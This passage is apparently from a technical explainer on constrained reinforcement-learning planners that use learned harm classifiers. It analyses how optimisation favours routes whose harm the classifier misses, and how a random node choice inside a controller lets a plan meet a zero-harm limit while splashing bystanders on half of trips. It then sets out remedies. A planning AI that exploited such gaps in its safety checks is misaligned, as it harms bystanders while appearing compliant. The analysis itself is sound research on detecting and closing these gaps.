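The visit counts add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the predicted and true totals differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 1, so a plan with a predicted total of 0.1 could have a true total of 1.1. If harm can happen only once per trip, its expected total never exceeds 1, so the bound is useless. If every trip is known to end after 28 steps, the bound falls to about 0.25, which is still more than twice a limit of 0.1.

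The equation is more informative than the bound because it weights each error by how often the agent encounters it, while the bound assumes the worst error at every step. If a repair costs 1.05 instead of 1 and all other predictions are right, the delivery robot's plan with 1.8 repairs costs 0.09 more than predicted. With ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the general bound on this difference is 0.5.

### Test accuracy and the new plan

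For history-dependent harm, CASP's controllers classify each trip once, at the end. A plan's true harm rate is therefore its predicted rate, plus the share of trips where the controller misses harm (false negatives), minus the share it wrongly flags as harmful (false positives). If the predicted rate is zero, every harmful trip is a false negative.

A test set measures how common false negatives are on old trips. Suppose a classifier misses the harm in an alley that 10 of 1,000 test trips go through, and is right about the other 990, so its accuracy is 99%. But if the alley is the fastest way to the goal, the planner sends the car through it every time, and every trip causes harm.

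If no trip is more than C times as likely under the new plan as in the test data, the error rate grows by at most a factor of C. In the alley example, C is 100. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) avoids guarantees that rest on such a ratio, because it is hard to estimate and can be infinite when another policy does something absent from the data. If a tenth of the actions in CASP's training trips were random choices among eight moves, a detour that needs five particular unusual moves would appear about three times in 10 billion trips.

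The controller can work with much less, because it only needs to have seen similar sequences of observations. A car that slows down at every puddle produces a sequence with no splashes, which should be easy to classify. That may be why CASP's plans caused almost no harm in simulation, even though the controllers misclassified roughly one test trip in ten.

### Why planning favours missed harm

The planner ends up in the alley because it chooses the behaviour with the highest reward among those the classifier predicts are safe. When the classifier misses a harmful shortcut, that shortcut remains available to the planner and earns more reward than every slower, harmless route.

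Suppose a planner can choose between one harmless route and nine faster, harmful ones, and the classifier misses each harmful route independently with probability 0.1. The planner takes a harmful route if the classifier misses at least one, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9⁹ ≈ 61%. With twenty harmful routes, the probability is 88%. If the harmful routes have similar features, the classifier tends to miss all of them or none, and the probability is closer to 10%.

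This is a case of the optimizer's curse, a bias towards options whose value the decision-maker has overestimated. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) adds that aggressive optimisation moves the data away from where estimates are reliable, which leaves more error to exploit. Minimising predicted harm, as in problem B, doesn't avoid the bias, because it favours plans whose harm the model underestimates.

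Researchers often overlook the problem. In a survey of papers on data-driven decisions, *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) found that 47% justified evaluating a plan with an estimated model by citing the model's predictive accuracy. Only 6% used robust optimisation to allow for uncertain parameters. The bias may even be worse for restricted models such as linear regression, so a seven-node controller's small size does not protect it.

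If a plan earns much more than a careful expert's demonstration, a likely explanation is that the learned constraint misses some harm. Zhang and colleagues use the same reasoning to infer constraints.

### A coin toss inside the controller

CASP can also underestimate harm in a way that no test of the classifier would reveal. Srivastava and colleagues don't discuss the case below, but it follows from their equations.

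Suppose a controller moves from its start node to node A or node B with probability 0.5 each, whatever it observes. From A, the controller outputs "none" whether or not the car then splashes. From B, it outputs "mild" if the car splashes and "none" if it doesn't.

The policy π(a|u,s) can read the node, so it can splash in A and drive slowly in B. The harm row then gives

y(mild) = y(A, puddle, fast) × 0 + y(B, puddle, fast) × 1 = 0,

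and the plan meets a limit of zero while splashing on half of all trips. If an engineer gives one of those trips to the same controller as a classifier, the predicted probability of mild harm is 0.5, because the classifier averages over both nodes. Over all trips, including those without a splash, the average is 0.25.

The harm row correctly counts the outputs of the controller that runs alongside the car, but the controller's node depends on a random draw by the agent's own software. Two cars with identical histories can therefore be in different nodes, even though they get bystanders equally wet.

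The training data cannot rule out such a controller. Suppose people label half of all splashing trips "mild" and the other half "none". A controller with one ordinary node that outputs "mild" with probability 0.5 after a splash fits these labels exactly as well as the controller with A and B. With the one-node controller, a limit of zero forbids splashing altogether.

There are several ways to close the gap:

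- Require deterministic moves between nodes, so that the history determines the node. The outputs can stay random. This may fit the data less well.
- Replace the sampled node with the probability of each node given the history. This is exact, but the number of different probability lists can grow quickly with the length of the trip.
- Simulate the finished plan and score its trips with the controller as a classifier. This is cheap, but it only detects the problem.

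Forbidding the policy to read the node would not work within the linear program, because requiring the same action probabilities in every node is not a linear constraint on the visit counts. Forbidding this would also remove the memory that the controller was meant to supply.

### Tighter limits

If the true cost of any plan exceeds its predicted cost by at most a margin m, a planner can keep the true cost within the limit d by planning with the limit d − m. Bai and colleagues put such a margin into the program over visit counts, and the program stays linear. The margin reduces the reward by roughly m times the constraint's Lagrange multiplier.

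When the task has a slack, tightening the cost limit d by the margin m can leave no plan that satisfies the constraints. Problem C has a solution only if W(d − m), the best reward under the tightened limit, is at least V* − ζ. The table shows this condition applied to the delivery robot's limit of 1.8 repairs.

| Slack | Strictest limit that a plan can meet | Largest margin |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.72 | 0.08 |
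| 5 | 1.37 | 0.43 |
| 6 | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 1.47 |
| 9 | 0 | 1.80 |

An error of up to 0.05 in each step's cost calls for a margin of 0.5 by the general bound, so a slack of 5 is too small. But suppose the planner knows that only the cost of repairs is uncertain. It can then raise that cost to 1.05 and keep the limit at 1.8. The robot still has a plan within a slack of 5, and it earns 64.95 instead of 65.2. More generally, if the error at each state and action is at most e(s,a), the planner can use the row

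Σ_{s,a} [ĉ(s,a) + e(s,a)] y(s,a) ≤ d,

which costs less reward than a uniform margin because plans pay only for the uncertainty they meet.

A tighter limit doesn't help against a confident false negative. The alley has a predicted harm of zero, which satisfies any limit, and CASP's main tests already used limits of zero. The designer would have to raise the predictions instead, for example by giving every unfamiliar sequence of observations a harm probability of at least 0.05. If every route includes an unfamiliar sequence, a limit of zero becomes infeasible, and the user has to accept a positive limit.

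*Feasibility-Aware Decision-Focused Learning for Predicting Parameters in the Constraints* (2025) trains a predictor to make plans less likely to break the true constraints, rather than for accuracy alone. But predictions conservative enough to guarantee feasibility can produce extremely poor plans.

### Fresh labels

A more direct remedy is to ask people about the trips that the new plan produces. The method in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) repeatedly collects trajectories from the current policy, gets safety feedback on segments of them, refits the cost classifier and improves the policy with the new costs. In the alley example, a few labels would be enough to reveal the error. The planner would then move to its next choice, which could be another false negative, so the method needs new labels after every change of plan.

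If 300 independent trips in a row are harmless, the true harm rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. Labelling 300 trips at ten seconds each takes 50 minutes, and each new plan needs its own labels. If the trips take place on real roads, the missed harm occurs while people are collecting the labels. A simulator avoids this, but the labels are useful only if people can recognise the harm in a simulated trip, and the simulator may lack the same detail that the designers overlooked.

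### Worst-case planning over several models

A planner can also list all the cost models that fit the data and require the plan to meet the limit under each. For costs that depend only on the state and action, this adds one row per model to the linear program. If each cost can lie anywhere within e(s,a) of its estimate ĉ(s,a), a single row with costs ĉ(s,a) + e(s,a) covers the worst case.

With controllers, this quickly becomes impractical because the plan has to track the node of each one. Keeping all ten controllers that CASP trains, with seven nodes each, would multiply the number of states by 7¹⁰, or about 280 million. A more practical approach would be to plan with one controller, score the resulting trips with the other nine, and have people label the trips on which the controllers disagree.

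### Errors in the transition probabilities

So far, only the harm has been uncertain. If the planner also has to estimate the transition probabilities, its visit counts can be wrong too. Suppose a fast job actually sends the delivery robot to Repair with probability 0.6 instead of the estimated 0.5. The plan for a limit of 1.8, which works fast with probability 0.488, then leads to 2.08 repairs.

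The value difference lemma, which *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* applies to tasks with a fixed number of steps, shows where the extra repairs come from. In a discounted problem it reads

V_c(π) − V̂_c(π) = γ Σ_{s,a} y(s,a) Σ_{s′} [T(s,a,s′) − T̂(s,a,s′)] V̂_c(s′),

where the hats mark the planner's estimates and y is the true visit count. In the robot's model, the expected cost from Repair is 2.62 and from Ready 1.8, a difference of 0.82. Each fast job leads to Repair with an extra probability of 0.1, one step later, which adds 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.074. The robot does 3.86 fast jobs, so the total excess is 0.28. Since V̂_c can be as large as 1/(1 − γ), an error in the transition probabilities can do far more damage than an equally large error in a cost.

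If the estimate of 0.5 comes from 100 fast jobs, its standard error is 0.05, and a true value of 0.6, two standard errors higher, is just about plausible. After 10,000 jobs, the value two standard errors above the estimate is 0.51, which leads to 1.83 repairs. A hundred times as much data reduces the excess to a tenth.

Alternatively, the owner can plan for the bad case by assuming 0.6, which makes the robot work fast with probability 0.407. If the true value is 0.5, the robot then earns 64.47 instead of 65.2. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to this approach, describes a set of plausible transition probabilities around the estimate, with a radius that can depend on how often each transition has been observed. The robot's worst case is obvious, but in larger problems the worst case depends on the policy, so a single set of flow equations no longer describes it. *Rectified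 Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) combines such sets with cost limits. As its title indicates, the method does not require the constrained optimum to equal the lowest Lagrangian bound, as the usual search for Lagrange multipliers does.

Satija and colleagues cite experiments in which worst-case planning produced overly conservative policies. They also cite a proof that finding the policy with the best worst-case improvement over an existing one is NP-hard.

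One small experiment suggests that transition errors can be more dangerous than constraint errors. In *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026), a planner had to steer around a forbidden disk without leaving a square workspace. It stopped short of the goal when noise was added to the measured distances, and also when it used a distance model trained on only half the workspace. But when it had exact distances and a wrong model of its own speed, it broke the constraints in three of five runs. The experiment covers only one environment. Constraint errors also probably looked safer there than they would in the alley example, because a false alarm anywhere along a path can block the whole path.

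### How many samples are enough?

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) gives bounds on the number of samples needed from a simulator that can draw a next state for any state and action. With high probability, the final policy must have a reward within ε of the optimum and satisfy either relaxed feasibility (exceeding the cost limit by at most ε) or strict feasibility (not exceeding it).

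When small violations are allowed, the required number of samples is of the same order as for an MDP without constraints. The method loosens the limit slightly in the estimated model so that it does not exclude the true best policy by mistake. When no violation is allowed, the method tightens the limit, and the number of samples depends on the margin m by which the safest policy stays within the true limit.

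The reason is that the constraint's dual variable, the reward lost per unit of tightening, can be as high as roughly 1/((1 − γ)m) if rewards are at most 1 per step. To lose at most ε in reward, the planner can tighten the limit by only about ε(1 − γ)m, so it has to estimate the costs to within about that amount. The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, which adds a factor of 1/((1 − γ)²m²). Vaswani and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

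Later papers extend these results. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) covers K limits. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* covers average rewards, where b bounds the time before the agent settles into a recurring set of states and h measures how much the starting state can affect total reward. The 2026 paper on online CMDPs assumes no simulator, so the agent has to reach each state itself in episodes of H steps. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. S and A are the numbers of states and actions.

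| Setting | Small violations allowed | No violation |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted, one limit | SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) | SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²m²) |
| Discounted, K limits | K · SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) | K³ · SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²m²) |
| Average reward | SA(b + h)/ε² | SA(b + h)/(ε²m²) |
| Online, H steps (episodes) | SAH³/ε² | SAH⁵/(ε²m²) |

For a driving grid with 450 states, eight moves, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the first row gives 3.6 billion samples. Allowing no violation, with a margin of 10, raises this to 360 billion. These are worst-case figures, and an engineer who knows how a car moves needs far fewer samples. Still, they show how much sampling CASP avoids by assuming known transition probabilities. For problems with too many states to list, *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) studies the same two guarantees, assuming the model is linear in a set of features.

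The near-optimal discounted bounds apply to algorithms that adjust the constraint's Lagrange multiplier step by step and add small random amounts to the rewards. Vaswani and colleagues also give a bound for planners that estimate the transition probabilities and then use any solver, such as the linear program, but it has S² in place of S. On the driving grid, this makes the bound on the number of samples 450 times as large. They leave open whether the extra factor is necessary.

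All these guarantees concern the final policy. The method in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) also keeps the expected cost within the limit in every episode of learning, with high probability. The agent starts with a policy known to be strictly safe and uses it until the cost estimates are accurate enough. In each later episode, it adds an uncertainty bonus to every estimated cost and solves a linear program with the inflated costs. The switch happens once the bonuses are small enough to guarantee that this program has a solution. Each bonus is (1 + HS) times a term that shrinks with the square root of the number of visits, where H is the number of steps per episode and S is the number of states. With 450 states and 28 steps, reducing the bonus to 0.01 takes more than a trillion visits to each state-action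 pair, so the guarantee is far too cautious for practical use.

### Staying near the data

If an agent has only recorded data, its planner can avoid behaviour that the data don't cover. Satija and colleagues start from the policy π_b that produced the data and limit how far the new policy may move away from it in each state:

Σ_a e(s,a) |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε.

Here e(s,a) is large where data are scarce, so the policy can change freely only where there are many examples. Multiplying the inequality by the visit count y(s) and splitting each absolute value into a pair of inequalities makes it linear in y(s,a), so a planner could add it to the linear program over visit counts.

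Satija and colleagues also require every objective to be at least as good as under π_b, up to a small error and with high probability. A solution always exists because π_b itself meets these conditions. They tested the method on sepsis treatment data. The guarantee is useful for a hospital whose current treatment is reasonable, but much less useful for avoiding side effects. In CASP's tests, the original policy caused harm in nearly every run, so a new policy could satisfy the guarantee and still do the same. If the user sets a stricter limit that the data cannot support, the method may return no solution.

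*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a learned safety check fails in this setting. The agent generates 16 candidate actions that resemble those in the data, discards those the check rejects, and takes the remaining action with the highest predicted reward. On three simulated tasks, between 12.5% and 25.7% of the steps before a violation used an action the check had accepted. The paper calls these false positives because it treats "safe" as the positive result. Later actions may have caused some of these violations. The agent still met its cost limits on every task.

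When Keswani and colleagues varied the number of candidate actions from 1 to 64 on five tasks, the cost hardly ever rose, even though choosing the highest reward among accepted actions should favour actions whose harm the check missed. On a hopping robot, going from 1 candidate to 16 cut the normalised cost from 0.40 to zero and raised the normalised return from 0.50 to 0.83. All the candidates came from a model trained to stay close to the recorded actions, where the check was probably most reliable. A linear program without such a restriction chooses among all possible policies.

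*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* similarly finds that optimising an imperfect reward beyond a critical point often lowers true performance, and it derives a rule for stopping before that point. An exact solver has no natural place to stop early, so limiting how far the plan can depart from familiar behaviour may be the closest substitute. However, this limit also rules out good detours that nobody has tried.
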